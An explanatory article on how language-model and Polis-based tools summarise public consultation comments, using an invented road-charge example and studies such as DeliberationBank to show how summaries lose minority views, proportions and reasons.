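# AI tools for public deliberation that keep the range and depth of people's views

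## What it means to summarise opinions without flattening them

Public deliberation is the exchange of reasons about a shared question before someone decides it. Town meetings and online consultations both attempt this, and both produce more talk than a decision-maker can use directly. Someone therefore has to aggregate the many individual views or votes, which means turning them into one output, such as a summary, a map of opinion, a set of statements or a decision. From the 1930s, the usual tool for this was the opinion poll, in which people choose among answers that a pollster wrote. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, trace the development from polls to online platforms where people write statements and vote on each other's, and then to language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, summarise and write it. A language model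 can turn thousands of comments in people's own words into a page of prose.

Deliberation, unlike a count of opinions, gives people the chance to drop a view after hearing the case against it. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) distinguish deliberation from merely adding up preferences by its reflection, mutual justification and changes of preference. A bad summary can therefore spoil the deliberation as well as the decision, because participants cannot answer an objection they never saw.

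Small groups can manage without a summary for a while. A citizens' assembly brings together a cross-section of residents, typically 50 to 200 people according to Enríquez and colleagues, to work through a policy question. If 100 members speak for three minutes each, everyone has heard everyone in five hours. But assemblies are slow and expensive to organise, as Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues point out in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, and they leave out nearly the whole population. If a city opens the question to all and 5,000 people write in, reading the comments at three minutes each takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. No councillor will do that, so councillors have to rely on a summary of the comments.

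Flattening is the loss, during aggregation, of positions, their relative size, the reasons behind them or the differences within a group. AI researchers also use the word for a related problem. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared people's answers with those of models prompted to answer as members of the same demographic groups, and the models' answers varied less for every group. In a consultation, people give their own answers, and any flattening happens later, when those answers are aggregated.

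### One hundred comments on a road charge

An invented example shows what a summary can lose. A city proposes road pricing, a fee for driving into the centre, and receives 100 comments.

| Comments | Position | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Support | Cleaner air |
| 20 | Support | Only if bus fares fall |
| 25 | Oppose | Cost |
| 15 | Oppose | Disabled drivers have no alternative |

A first attempt at a summary might read, "Most residents support the charge for the sake of cleaner air, some only if bus fares fall. Opponents object to the cost." Every statement is true, but the summary omits the 15 people who cannot board a bus. A councillor will conclude that cost is the only objection and may offer a discount, which would not help those 15. The summary falls short on *range*, meaning how many of the distinct positions people hold appear in the output (here, three out of four).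 Minority views, those that few participants hold, are the most likely to be left out, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that language-model summaries tend to under-represent them.

A more scrupulous writer includes all four positions and gives supporters and opponents a paragraph of the same length, which completes the range but makes a 60–40 split look even. Researchers on automatic summaries have long had two views on whether this is a fault. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) describes both equal representation of groups and representation in proportion to their share of the input, without recommending either. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) defines a summary as unfair if it under-represents a group, and lets the user choose the target shares. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi,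 2026) measures both equality, as the gap between the most and least represented camps, and proportionality, as the distance between the mix of views in the input and the mix in the output. The two-paragraph summary is perfect by the first measure and ten percentage points off by the second. An official who wants to know how opinion is divided needs the standard of *proportion*, which is whether the space a position gets in the output matches the share of people who hold it.

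Huang and colleagues also found that the 13 models they tested under-represented centrist views and over-represented partisan ones. These were open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, well behind today's best, and they were summarising news articles, so the finding is only indirect evidence about summaries of public comments. If it also applies there, a summary could under-represent the 20 conditional supporters, whose views fall between the camps.

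The summary "Sixty per cent of residents support the charge" is numerically correct, but it merges those 20 with the 40 who want cleaner air. If the city introduces the charge without changing bus fares, the 20 may withdraw their support, leaving 40 people for the plan and 60 against it. The summary hides this possible majority against the plan.

Finally, a summary can keep every position but give no reasons, as in "Forty residents support the charge, 20 support it conditionally and 40 oppose it." The numbers are exact, but the city can do almost nothing with them. It can't tell what condition the 20 residents set, or that the opponents are two groups with different reasons.

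The last two summaries both lack *depth*, meaning that they don't keep the reasons, conditions and experiences behind a position. Experiences are the easiest to lose. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, observes that deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning over personal stories, although stories connect an abstract policy to somebody's life. He suggests that language models could rewrite a story as a structured argument so that institutions take it seriously. That may help the comment get heard, but it may also remove the detail that made the problem clear, such as the station without a lift.

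The four failures leave out two further goals, which even a careful version of each summary would miss. One is to record *intensity*, meaning how much a person cares about an issue rather than which side they take. One of the 25 may be mildly annoyed at the fee, while one of the 15 stands to lose the only way of reaching a hospital, yet each counts as one comment. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), an account of ten teams that the company paid to test public input on the behaviour of AI, describes a real case. In every session, one team found a small group who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced outcomes that this group strongly disagreed with. Written comments are poor evidence of intensity because an angry comment does not necessarily mean that the writer has a lot at stake, so a tool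 probably has to ask people how much they care.

The other is *traceability*, or whether a reader can follow a sentence in the output back to the contributions it is based on. Someone who has only the first bad summary cannot tell that 15 people are missing. Summerfield and colleagues warn that language-model summaries may omit essential details or distort the intended meaning, and a reader can catch this only by checking the contributions. Revel and Pénigaud call it "highly precarious" to ask the model which comments led to which sentence, because models invent material and change their answers depending on how the request is worded. A sounder design would number the comments before anyone summarises them and attach the relevant numbers to each sentence of the summary, so that a person can look them up.

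### Where the goals conflict

One hundred comments on a proposed charge on driving are easy to summarise if they fall into four positions: 40 people support the charge because they want cleaner air, 20 support it only if bus fares fall, 25 oppose it because of the cost, and 15 oppose it because disabled drivers have no alternative. Real consultations are rarely this simple. If the report to the council is limited to 120 words, four positions get 30 words each, enough for the reason and perhaps an example. With 24 positions, each gets five words, which is only enough for a label. The writer has to lose range by leaving out positions or lose depth by leaving out reasons. A better language model will not remove this choice, because the limit is the reader's time. Links to a longer version help readers who follow them.

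Giving each view space in proportion to its support causes a different problem. In a 100-word summary, strict proportion allows the 15 opponents 15 words. "Fifteen residents object that disabled drivers have no alternative to driving into the centre" takes 14, which leaves no room to explain who these drivers are or whether an exemption would satisfy them. The 40 who want cleaner air get 40 words for a point that needs five. A serious objection gets little space because few people hold it, even though it may be the one comment that should change the plan.

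In *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to strict proportion on similar grounds. In their example, 67% of a product's reviews are positive and mostly repeat two points, while the other 33% are negative and spread over four. Under the proportional rule, a summary that makes one of the positive points twice counts as fairer than one that avoids the repetition. They propose equal coverage instead, meaning that the chance that a summary sentence covers a given document should not depend on the document's group. A single sentence may cover many documents that make the same point.

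The two rules give different results for the road charge. Suppose a summary has four sentences, one per position. Each comment is covered by exactly one of the four sentences, whichever side it is on, so the summary meets equal coverage. But supporters are 60% of the people and get only half the sentences, so it fails strict proportion. Li and colleagues had human judges compare the rules and found that their own was closer to what they mean by fairness. The test was small, with three judges for each of 25 sets of short product reviews, and it included only cases where the two rules disagreed.

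Equal coverage doesn't show how many people hold each opinion, but numbers can. Li and colleagues note that language models can write "most" or "a few", and in a consultation the writer can print the figures 40, 20, 25 and 15. Each opinion can then get as much space as it needs to be explained. This seems the better arrangement for the road charge, provided the figures come from a real count. A tool's designers would have to test whether readers attend more to a printed figure than to the length of a paragraph.

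### One agreed text or several positions

Someone first has to decide whether a tool should look for one text that most people will accept or set several positions side by side. OpenAI notes in its report that a process that must yield a single outcome may have to trade off consensus against an adequate picture of the diversity of opinion.

One argument for a single text is that the city will either introduce the charge or not, and groups that have to act need a common position. Some agreement also goes unnoticed until somebody looks for it. One team in OpenAI's programme wrote policy guidelines with American participants, including one on vaccine information, and every guideline drew over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. In the invented city, many of the 60 supporters might well accept an exemption for disabled drivers, but nobody asked them, so their comments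 do not show whether they would. A consensus text is a guess about what participants agree on until they have voted on it.

Against this, Revel and Pénigaud argue that the comments don't contain a single collective will that a good enough method could recover. In their example, seven voters rank three options, a, b and c. Four rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; one ranks them c, b, a. If the option with the most first places wins, a wins with four. If an option earns two points for each first place and one for each second, b beats a by nine points to eight. Both rules are defensible, so the winner depends on which rule someone chose before the count.

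Rules that look for common ground involve such choices too. Revel and Pénigaud compare a statement that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve with one that 30% and 35% approve. A rule that rewards support across parties ranks the second higher, because at least 30% of each party approves of it, compared with 10% for the first. If the parties are the same size, the second statement has 32.5% approval overall and the first has 45%. There may be good reasons to want that result, but a reader who sees only the winning statement will not learn that it depended on the choice of rule.

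Setting out several positions keeps such choices visible, but it leaves more work to the official, who may pick whichever position suits them. It can also make a fringe view look as well supported as a mainstream one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call this false balance in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, and suggest stating how much support each view has.

Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool that would report areas of agreement alongside irreconcilable differences, with the reasons behind both, as a guide to further debate and never as a binding decision. The tool has not been trialled. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a working attempt in which a language model drafts a "bridging statement" for a political party, meant to find common ground while keeping as much of the members' diversity as possible. The members, who are AI agents standing in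 for lawmakers, then judge how well the draft represents them and say what to keep, add or correct. The exercise therefore cannot show whether real politicians would recognise their views in the result. For a consultation that informs a later vote, reporting several positions with the level of support for each looks like the safer default. A single text makes more sense when the group that produced it has to act on it.

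### Agglomerative and inclusive AI

Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy (2023), in *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, give the contrast a mathematical form. They write about AI systems that answer questions, rather than about summaries of comments, and treat such a system as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. An agglomerative AI aims at the one best answer to each prompt, as if the whole population were a single typical person. An inclusive AI spreads its answers to reflect the variety of preferences. At the extreme it is "maximally inclusive", which means that for every prompt x and every answer y,

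A(y | x) = P(y | x).

A(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives answer y, and P(y | x) is the share of the population who would choose y if they could choose any answer.

If 60% of a population would answer yes and 40% no when asked whether the city should introduce the charge, the maximally inclusive AI answers yes and no in those proportions, while the agglomerative AI always answers yes.

The usual way of comparing AI systems favours the agglomerative AI. A judge, drawn at random from the population, sees one answer from each system and picks the better. In 60% of contests both systems answer yes, and the judge picks between them at random. In the other 40% the inclusive AI answers no, and the judge prefers yes with probability 0.6. The agglomerative AI therefore wins 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. Arumugam and colleagues prove more generally that for any AI, there is one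 that gives a single fixed answer to each prompt and does at least as well on average in such contests.

They propose a different score, based on the probability a system gave to the answer the judge chose, relative to the probability it gave to the two answers shown. The score is logarithmic, so a system that gave the chosen answer no probability takes an infinite penalty. In the 60/40 population, this happens to the always-yes AI whenever its rival says no and the judge agrees, which is on average 16 contests out of 100. Under a standard model of how people choose, the maximally inclusive AI scores at least as well on average as any competitor.

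The difference matters for decisions. One of their proofs uses values that fit the road charge. Supporters value a plain charge at 1 and a charge with exemptions at 2/3, while opponents value them at 0 and 1. Across the 60/40 population, the plain charge averages 0.6 and the charge with exemptions averages 0.8. An official who consults the agglomerative AI hears only yes, however often she asks, so she chooses the plain charge despite its lower average.

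An AI that is inclusive in this sense would still make a poor report to a council, because its range of views appears only across many answers, and a councillor who asks once gets a yes or a no. Sorensen and colleagues later called this property distributional pluralism, meaning that a model gives each answer as often as the population does, and distinguished it from Overton pluralism, in which one response contains all the reasonable answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the distinction and notes that longer chatbot answers typically include a few varied perspectives, though this falls short of including them all. Arumugam and colleagues considered a single response that lays out the whole range, but rejected it as too cumbersome to read. That objection is fair for an author choosing among dozens of draft articles, but the four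 positions on the road charge fit in a sentence.

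## DeliberationBank: what language-model summaries leave out

The road charge is an invented case, but measuring how much a language model omits requires real comments. Zhu, Yang and colleagues collected 3,000 comments for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025, later revised). They wrote ten questions and put each to 300 people in the United States. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed the participant's life. Language models then summarised sets of 10 to 300 answers. The researchers' dataset, DeliberationBank, contains the answers and people's judgements of the summaries.

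The models received instructions to write an overall summary of the comments and to give any statistics as percentages instead of absolute numbers. The instructions did not mention minority views, so the results show what an official would get from an ordinary request.

For the human judgements, six people read each of 750 summaries written by five models, giving 4,500 judgements. None of these readers had written the comments. Each reader first gave their own opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: how far it reflected their opinion (representativeness), how much useful information it contained (informativeness), whether it gave a balanced view (neutrality), and whether they would approve of policymakers using it (policy approval). Each reader also compared the summary with another one on the same question.

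Of the four dimensions, representativeness comes closest to measuring range, because a reader whose position is missing should give a low score. Informativeness is somewhat related to depth. None of the four measures proportion, so the scores would not show the error if a summary reflected everyone's opinion but reported a 60–40 split as 80–20.

### Why the researchers trained a judge

Zhu and colleagues wanted to test 18 models on ten questions and 11 input sizes, with three summaries for each combination, and to score every summary against every opinion that went into it. That comes to almost 700,000 opinion-summary pairs, far too many for people to score.

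The researchers tested whether general-purpose language models could replace human raters. They gave several models the opinions and summaries that people had already scored, then compared the models' scores with people's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 would mean no such relation. Without worked examples in the request, no model got above 0.4 on any dimension. Adding examples helped a little. With five of them, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness, but only 0.12 on informativeness.

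They therefore trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, from DeBERTa, a small language model. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, it estimates the four scores that person would give. They trained it on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900, where its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's. At 0.03 seconds per pair of opinion and summary, the whole job takes about six hours, while a language model that needs eight seconds per pair would take two months.

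A correlation of 0.48 is still moderate: the judge's scores account for roughly a quarter of the variation in people's scores. Some of the rest is personal taste, which no judge could predict from one written opinion. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers split the judgements at random between training and testing. Six people had scored each summary, so the training data almost certainly included each test summary with other readers' scores.

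Zhu and colleagues also tried the judge on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work. Its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 on informativeness. GPT-4.1, a much larger model that they trained on the same data, did worse on both. A city that wanted to use the judge for its own consultation would first have to collect ratings from its residents.

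### How the 18 models scored

GPT-5-Mini had the best overall score, 0.622, and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the worst, 0.550. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were all within 0.01 of the top. These numbers look like poor marks, but that is mostly an effect of the scale. To combine the ratings with the comparisons, Zhu and colleagues put both on a scale from −1 to 7 and then compressed it to run from 0 to 1:

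score = (rating + 1) / 8.

A rating of 1 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 5 becomes 0.75. The best model's score of 0.622 corresponds to a rating of about 4 out of 5, labelled "slightly good" for readers, and the worst model's 0.550 corresponds to 3.4.

Scores rose as the sets grew from 10 opinions to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. The result can be read more favourably, because the judge compares each summary only with the opinions that went into it. If the score stays level, a summary of 300 opinions reflects its 300 writers about as well as a summary of 100 reflects its 100. The models had more trouble with scattered opinions. They scored above their average on tipping and on real names in social media, where answers were concentrated, and lower on internet influencers, where answers were more dispersed.

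Zhu and colleagues tested two models on two questions and found that the order in which a model receives the comments had no effect on its summaries. The original abstract had reported an order effect, but the current version does not support that claim. Such an effect would be a serious fault, since an official could change the findings by sorting the file differently. Stanford's web page for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* still carries the earlier abstract, and Enríquez and colleagues repeat the claim in 2026, although two of them, Pei and Pentland, also co-wrote the DeliberationBank study. Two models and two questions are too few to rule out an order effect everywhere, so shuffling the comments is still an easy and useful precaution.

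### The minority study

An average score can barely change when a summary leaves out a minority's view. Suppose 95 people find their view in a summary and score it at 0.65, while five people find theirs missing and score it at 0.25. The average is 0.63, only 0.02 lower than if nobody had been left out.

Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a separate study on two of their questions, whether current US tariff policy does good or harm and how AI has changed people's lives. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each question, had the models summarise each set of 1,000 at once, and compared the representativeness scores of minority opinions with the scores of the other opinions.

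The study defined a minority view in two ways. Under the self-reported definition, participants said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Those who said yes counted as the minority, and those who were unsure counted with the rest. The statistical definition picks out opinions that are unusual among the 1,000, regardless of whether participants thought they were in the minority.

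The two definitions of a minority can pick out different people. For example, one participant might write that tariffs will bring factories back and think that most Americans disagree. He is in the self-reported minority even if 300 others wrote the same thing. Another might write that tariffs have doubled the price of the reeds she needs to repair old accordions. She assumes that most people dislike tariffs too, so she doesn't report being in the minority, although hardly any other comment resembles hers. In the study, the two definitions overlapped by less than 10%.

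Minority opinions scored lower under both definitions. The right-hand column converts each gap back into points on the readers' 1-to-5 scale.

| How the opinions were divided | Gap in representativeness (0 to 1) | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported minority, tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-reported minority, AI's effect on life | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Statistical minority, the two questions | 0.03 and 0.04 | 0.24 and 0.32 |
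| Random groups, as a control | 0.001 to 0.002 | about 0.01 to 0.02 |

The gap for the self-reported minority appeared with every model. The researchers think it was larger on tariffs because fewer people there called themselves a minority, which made their views easier to overlook.

The gaps are small in absolute terms, but the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.05 to 0.1 on representativeness. On tariffs, holding a minority view could therefore lower a participant's score by about as much as replacing the best model with the worst. An average gap can also hide a more serious problem. With the scores of 0.65 and 0.25 from the example above, the gap would be 0.08 if one minority opinion in five were missing altogether. It could also be 0.08 if every minority opinion appeared in a slightly vaguer form, which is a very different outcome for the people concerned.

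The random control makes it unlikely that the gaps are due to chance, but it does not show that the judge scores minority opinions fairly. A judge trained mainly on common opinions might give unusual ones a low score even when the summary includes them. Both definitions rely on the same judge, so their agreement doesn't rule this out. The judge could also make a real gap look smaller, because uncertain predictions tend to fall close to the average score. The most direct check would be to show the summaries to people in the minority and ask whether their views are represented.

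Another reason for caution in comparing models is that the judge and people ranked them differently on representativeness. When Zhu and colleagues ranked the five models whose summaries people had read, the two rankings correlated at only 0.60 on this measure, compared with 0.90 or more on informativeness, neutrality and policy approval. Swapping the first and third of five models lowers a perfect correlation to 0.60, and a random ordering does at least that well about one time in six. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that plain summaries under-represent minority views, but poor evidence about which model does so least.

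### Prompts and pipelines that make room for minority views

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer model might do better, but the minority gap appeared in both strong and weak models, and other research gives little reason to expect that larger models will close it. Huang and colleagues tested models on news articles and found that medium-sized ones were fairer than both smaller and larger ones. They also tried instructions meant to reduce bias, but the effect varied between model families, so an official can't count on getting a fair summary by asking for one.

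A more specific request is to count the opinions before summarising them. *REFER* (2025) divides the work among several instances of a language model. One works out how frequent each opinion is, another writes the summary, a third compares the summary with the frequencies and lists the discrepancies, and a fourth revises the text. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026), this kind of prompting can help larger models cover minority opinions better, but smaller models may struggle to extract the frequencies. The counts also come from a language model, so someone would still have to check them against the comments.

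Another remedy changes what the model reads. With a very large collection of documents, many systems first search for a few that match the user's question and give only those to the model. The search favours whatever most people wrote, so minority views can disappear before the model has written a word. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, choose the documents so that their mix of opinion matches the mix in the whole collection. A language model first places every document on a seven-step scale from −30, strongly negative, to +30, strongly positive. The program then adds documents one at a time, each time taking the one that brings the selection closest to the whole. Its measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance,

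W = 10 × Σ |F(s) − G(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of selected documents at step s or below, G(s) is the same share for the whole collection, and the sum runs over the first six steps. The 10 is the distance between steps.

If the 60 supporters of the road charge are at +20 and the 40 opponents are at −20, and the search returns five supporters, then F is 0 and G is 0.4 at each of the four steps from −20 to +10, so the distance is 10 × 4 × 0.4 = 16. Three supporters and two opponents would give a distance of 0. Thakur and colleagues reduced the average distance from 13.6 to 2.8 on hotel reviews, by 69% on car reviews, and by 43% on a forum for online sellers.

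The effect on the finished answers was smaller. A panel of five language models compared answers based on five documents each, and rated the method's answers better than those from an ordinary search in 51 of 156 cases, worse in eight and equal in 97. A simpler method, which only spreads the selection across different opinions, had 54 wins and seven losses. The new method did better when the panel assessed whether an answer reflected how common each view was, but the difference disappeared when the panel assessed only whether all the views were included. Matching the population seems to help more with representing views in proportion than with covering all of them.

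A single scale from negative to positive also leaves out people's reasons. The 25 people who oppose the road charge because of its cost and the 15 who are worried about disabled drivers might all score −20, so both opponents in a perfectly matched selection could be complaining about the cost. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method that may work better here because it classifies opinions along several dimensions before giving the model a small, balanced subset. The tests used product reviews, hotel reviews and political tweets.

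Aghaebe and colleagues go further and combine opinions with a fixed rule instead of leaving this to the language model that writes the summary. In their work on film reviews, a model first extracts each critic's verdict on aspects such as the plot and the performances. The rule then chooses the overall description that differs least from the individual verdicts, and a language model turns that description into prose. Strong models such as GPT-5 handled conflicting reviews reasonably well without the rule, but smaller ones did much worse. With the rule, weak models scored about as well as strong ones.

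The advantage for public deliberation is that anyone can inspect the rule, but the general formula doesn't specify how to combine the disagreements with individual critics. Adding them up amounts to majority voting. On the road charge, "support" disagrees with 40 people and "oppose" with 60, so the program would choose "support" and drop the opponents' view. A consultation would need a rule that passes both positions and their numbers on to the writer. The film test could not show whether readers would value that, because it judged summaries against the short overall verdict that the review site's staff write for each film.

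*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language models are a poor source for the views a summary leaves out, though it tested comments rather than summaries. The study collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and asked language models to comment on proposed rules. Only 18–30% of what the models wrote matched points that real people had made. Most models agreed most with the government and least with labour unions, and asking them to play particular kinds of people did not remove the skew.

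The same data show why the exact content of a comment can matter. Spangher and colleagues had a language model compare comments with the relevant parts of the final rules. Agencies had adopted wording directly from about 11% of the comments on provisions they changed and 26% of the comments on provisions they added. Comments written by the models tended to be broader than the human ones and to lack their evidence and personal experience. If summaries leave out the same kind of detail, officials may miss wording they could have used.

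A tool can avoid rewriting participants' comments by selecting some of them instead. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of doing this. Some use rules from voting theory to ensure that a sufficiently large group with shared views has at least one comment selected. Generative social choice applies the same idea to slates of statements. Such a rule would help the accordion repairer only if enough other people shared her view.

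## Polis: mapping opinion groups from votes

Polis, an open-source web application from 2012, also leaves participants' comments in their own words, but it adds votes. An organiser posts an open question, such as what should change in a town. Participants answer with short statements, ideally one idea each, and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They can't reply to statements, which prevents long arguments. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe how the software uses the votes to sort participants into opinion groups, whose members voted alike. The method doesn't use the wording of the statements, so it worked in Traditional Chinese without changes.

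Organisers usually write the first few statements, because the first participants need something to vote on. Polis then chooses each person's next statement at random, but some statements have a better chance than others. The chance is proportional to

priority = [A × (1 − S) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − n/5))]²,

where A is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement, S is the share who pass, n is the number of votes so far, and E measures how much the statement helps to tell people's positions apart. The last term is 9 for a statement with no votes and 2 for one with 15, so new statements get a strong boost. Popular statements get one too. If everything else is equal, people are 36 times as likely to see a statement with 60% support as one with 10%. An unpopular statement therefore collects fewer votes, unless it divides people sharply enough for E to make up the difference.

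### From a table of votes to two groups

Polis records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Suppose six residents vote on four statements about the road charge:

| | A: The city should introduce the charge | B: The charge will make the air cleaner | C: The charge is unfair to people who have to drive | D: Disabled drivers should be exempt |
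|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Carla | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Dev | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Eva | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Femi | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

A real conversation needs dozens of people, and Polis leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times, but the arithmetic is the same.

Each resident has four votes, so plotting them all directly would take four dimensions. Principal component analysis instead produces a two-dimensional map that keeps as much of the difference between people as possible. It gives each statement a weight and adds up each person's weighted votes, choosing the weights that spread people out the most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a wider spread.

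The first step is to subtract the average vote on each statement, which is 0 for A, B and C and 0.67 for D. Everyone who agrees with A also agrees with B and disagrees with C. The widest spread therefore comes from weighting these three equally, with a minus sign for C:

first coordinate = 0.58 × A + 0.58 × B − 0.58 × C.

Ana, Ben and Carla get 1.73, and the other three get −1.73. The second coordinate must be unrelated to the first, so it measures the only remaining difference, the vote on D. The four people who agreed with D get 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, while Ben and Eva get −0.67. The first coordinate accounts for 93% of the variation in the table and the second for 7%. In a real conversation, each coordinate combines votes on many statements, so a position on the map doesn't correspond to a view on any one of them.

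K-means clustering then groups people by their positions on the map. For two groups, it might start with one centre at Ana's position and another at Dev's. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. Ben and Carla join Ana, Eva and Femi join Dev, and nobody changes group in the second round. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the highest silhouette coefficient, which is close to 1 when people are much nearer to their own group than to the next nearest one. For this table, the coefficient is 0.81 with two groups, 0.74 with three and 0.67 with four, so Polis would show two groups.

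Suppose a seventh resident, Gita, agrees with A, C and D and passes on B. She wants the charge but thinks it is unfair to some drivers. On the same map her first coordinate is 0.58 − 0.58 = 0, halfway between the groups. K-means still assigns her to one of them, and anyone who reads only the group results will take her for an ordinary supporter or an ordinary opponent. The 20 people who would support the charge only if bus fares fell could easily be misread in the same way.

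Another problem is that hardly anyone votes on every statement, which leaves gaps in the table. Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, which pulls people with few votes towards the centre of the map. To compensate, it multiplies a person's coordinates by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. This doubles the distance from the centre for someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements. Small and colleagues themselves call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

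### Statements that divide and statements that unite

Once it has the groups, Polis looks for the statements that best describe them. It first estimates the probability that a member of group g casts vote v on statement c:

P(v, g, c) = (1 + votes of type v in the group) / (2 + all votes in the group).

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and prevent two or three votes from producing a probability of 0 or 1. To find statements that mark out a group, Polis compares its members with everyone else:

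R(v, g, c) = P(v, g, c) / P(v, everyone outside g, c).

All three supporters of the road charge agreed with statement A and none of the three opponents did, so the estimates are 4/5 and 1/5. The ratio of 4 means A describes the supporters well. On the exemption for disabled drivers, the estimate is 3/5 in both groups and the ratio is 1. Polis also multiplies the ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a high ratio based on a few votes doesn't rank first.

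For common ground, it uses group-aware consensus, which multiplies the probabilities of agreement across all the groups:

consensus(c) = P(agree, group 1, c) × P(agree, group 2, c) × …

*Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, describes the measure as a way to counter the "tyranny of the majority". Suppose 100 residents form a group of 80 and a group of 20, and all of them vote on three further statements.

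| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge should also apply at weekends | 68 | 2 | 70% | 0.11 |
| The income should pay for buses | 48 | 12 | 60% | 0.35 |
| Hospital staff on night shifts should be exempt | 8 | 2 | 10% | 0.01 |

Weekend charging ranks first in a simple majority count, but only two people in the smaller group want it. Its score is therefore 69/82 × 3/22 = 0.11, well below the score of the statement about buses. The 20 residents in the smaller group have as much influence on the score as the other 80.

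The ten residents who want an exemption for night-shift staff get no such protection, because they are spread evenly across the two groups. Their statement has too little support to count as consensus, and it doesn't distinguish the groups because 10% of each agree with it. It stays in the data but appears on neither list. The method therefore protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many statements and differently from other people.

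### Uber in Taiwan

Polis had its first large test in national policy-making in Taiwan in 2015. Volunteer programmers and activists had set up vTaiwan, a process that combined online deliberation with face-to-face meetings to prepare new rules. They used Polis to discuss whether and how Uber should operate, inviting taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertising on Facebook. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. After moderation and the removal of people who had cast fewer than seven votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants were left.

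Polis found one group in favour of Uber and one against, but both wanted compulsory liability insurance, fair regulation and better taxis. Small and colleagues point out that some of this agreement depended on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to disagree that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A pollster who asked only about drivers' manners would have recorded a division. Because participants can put the same issue in different ways, Polis has a better chance of finding a version that both sides accept.

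The map itself left out more than 70% of the variation in votes, since its first dimension captured 22% and its second 6.2%. Some of the missing variation is probably noise, but some must be real disagreement that has little to do with being for or against Uber. The organisers stopped recruiting once they had about as many participants as an opinion poll, but people who respond to invitations and advertisements are not a random sample, so the sizes of the two groups don't show how Taiwan was divided.

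The votes also do not record why people agreed. A passenger might support compulsory insurance because she is afraid of accidents, and a taxi driver because he wants Uber to have the same costs as he does. Both vote "agree", but they might want very different levels of cover, and the official who drafts the rule would not know. A participant can put a reason into a statement, but then someone who shares the position but not the reason has no good way to vote on it. The 2021 version had no way to record how strongly people felt either, though the developers planned to let people mark statements as important to them.

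### Language models and Bowling Green

The automatic report that Polis produces is mainly charts and lists of statements. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) say that turning this into something a mayor could use takes dozens of hours of skilled work. They tried Anthropic's language model Claude on a Polis conversation from 2018, in which about 2,000 people in Bowling Green, Kentucky, discussed what should change in the area.

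At first, Claude could read only part of the conversation at a time, so the researchers had it summarise batches of comments and then merge the results. One summary said that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which is too vague to show what the group believed. A later version of Claude could read all the comments at once and gave a clearer summary, in which one group wanted to treat addiction as a health issue and the other favoured harsher sentences for drug users. The researchers found that the earlier summaries matched their own analysis of the data, but they did not ask the participants whether the summaries were accurate.

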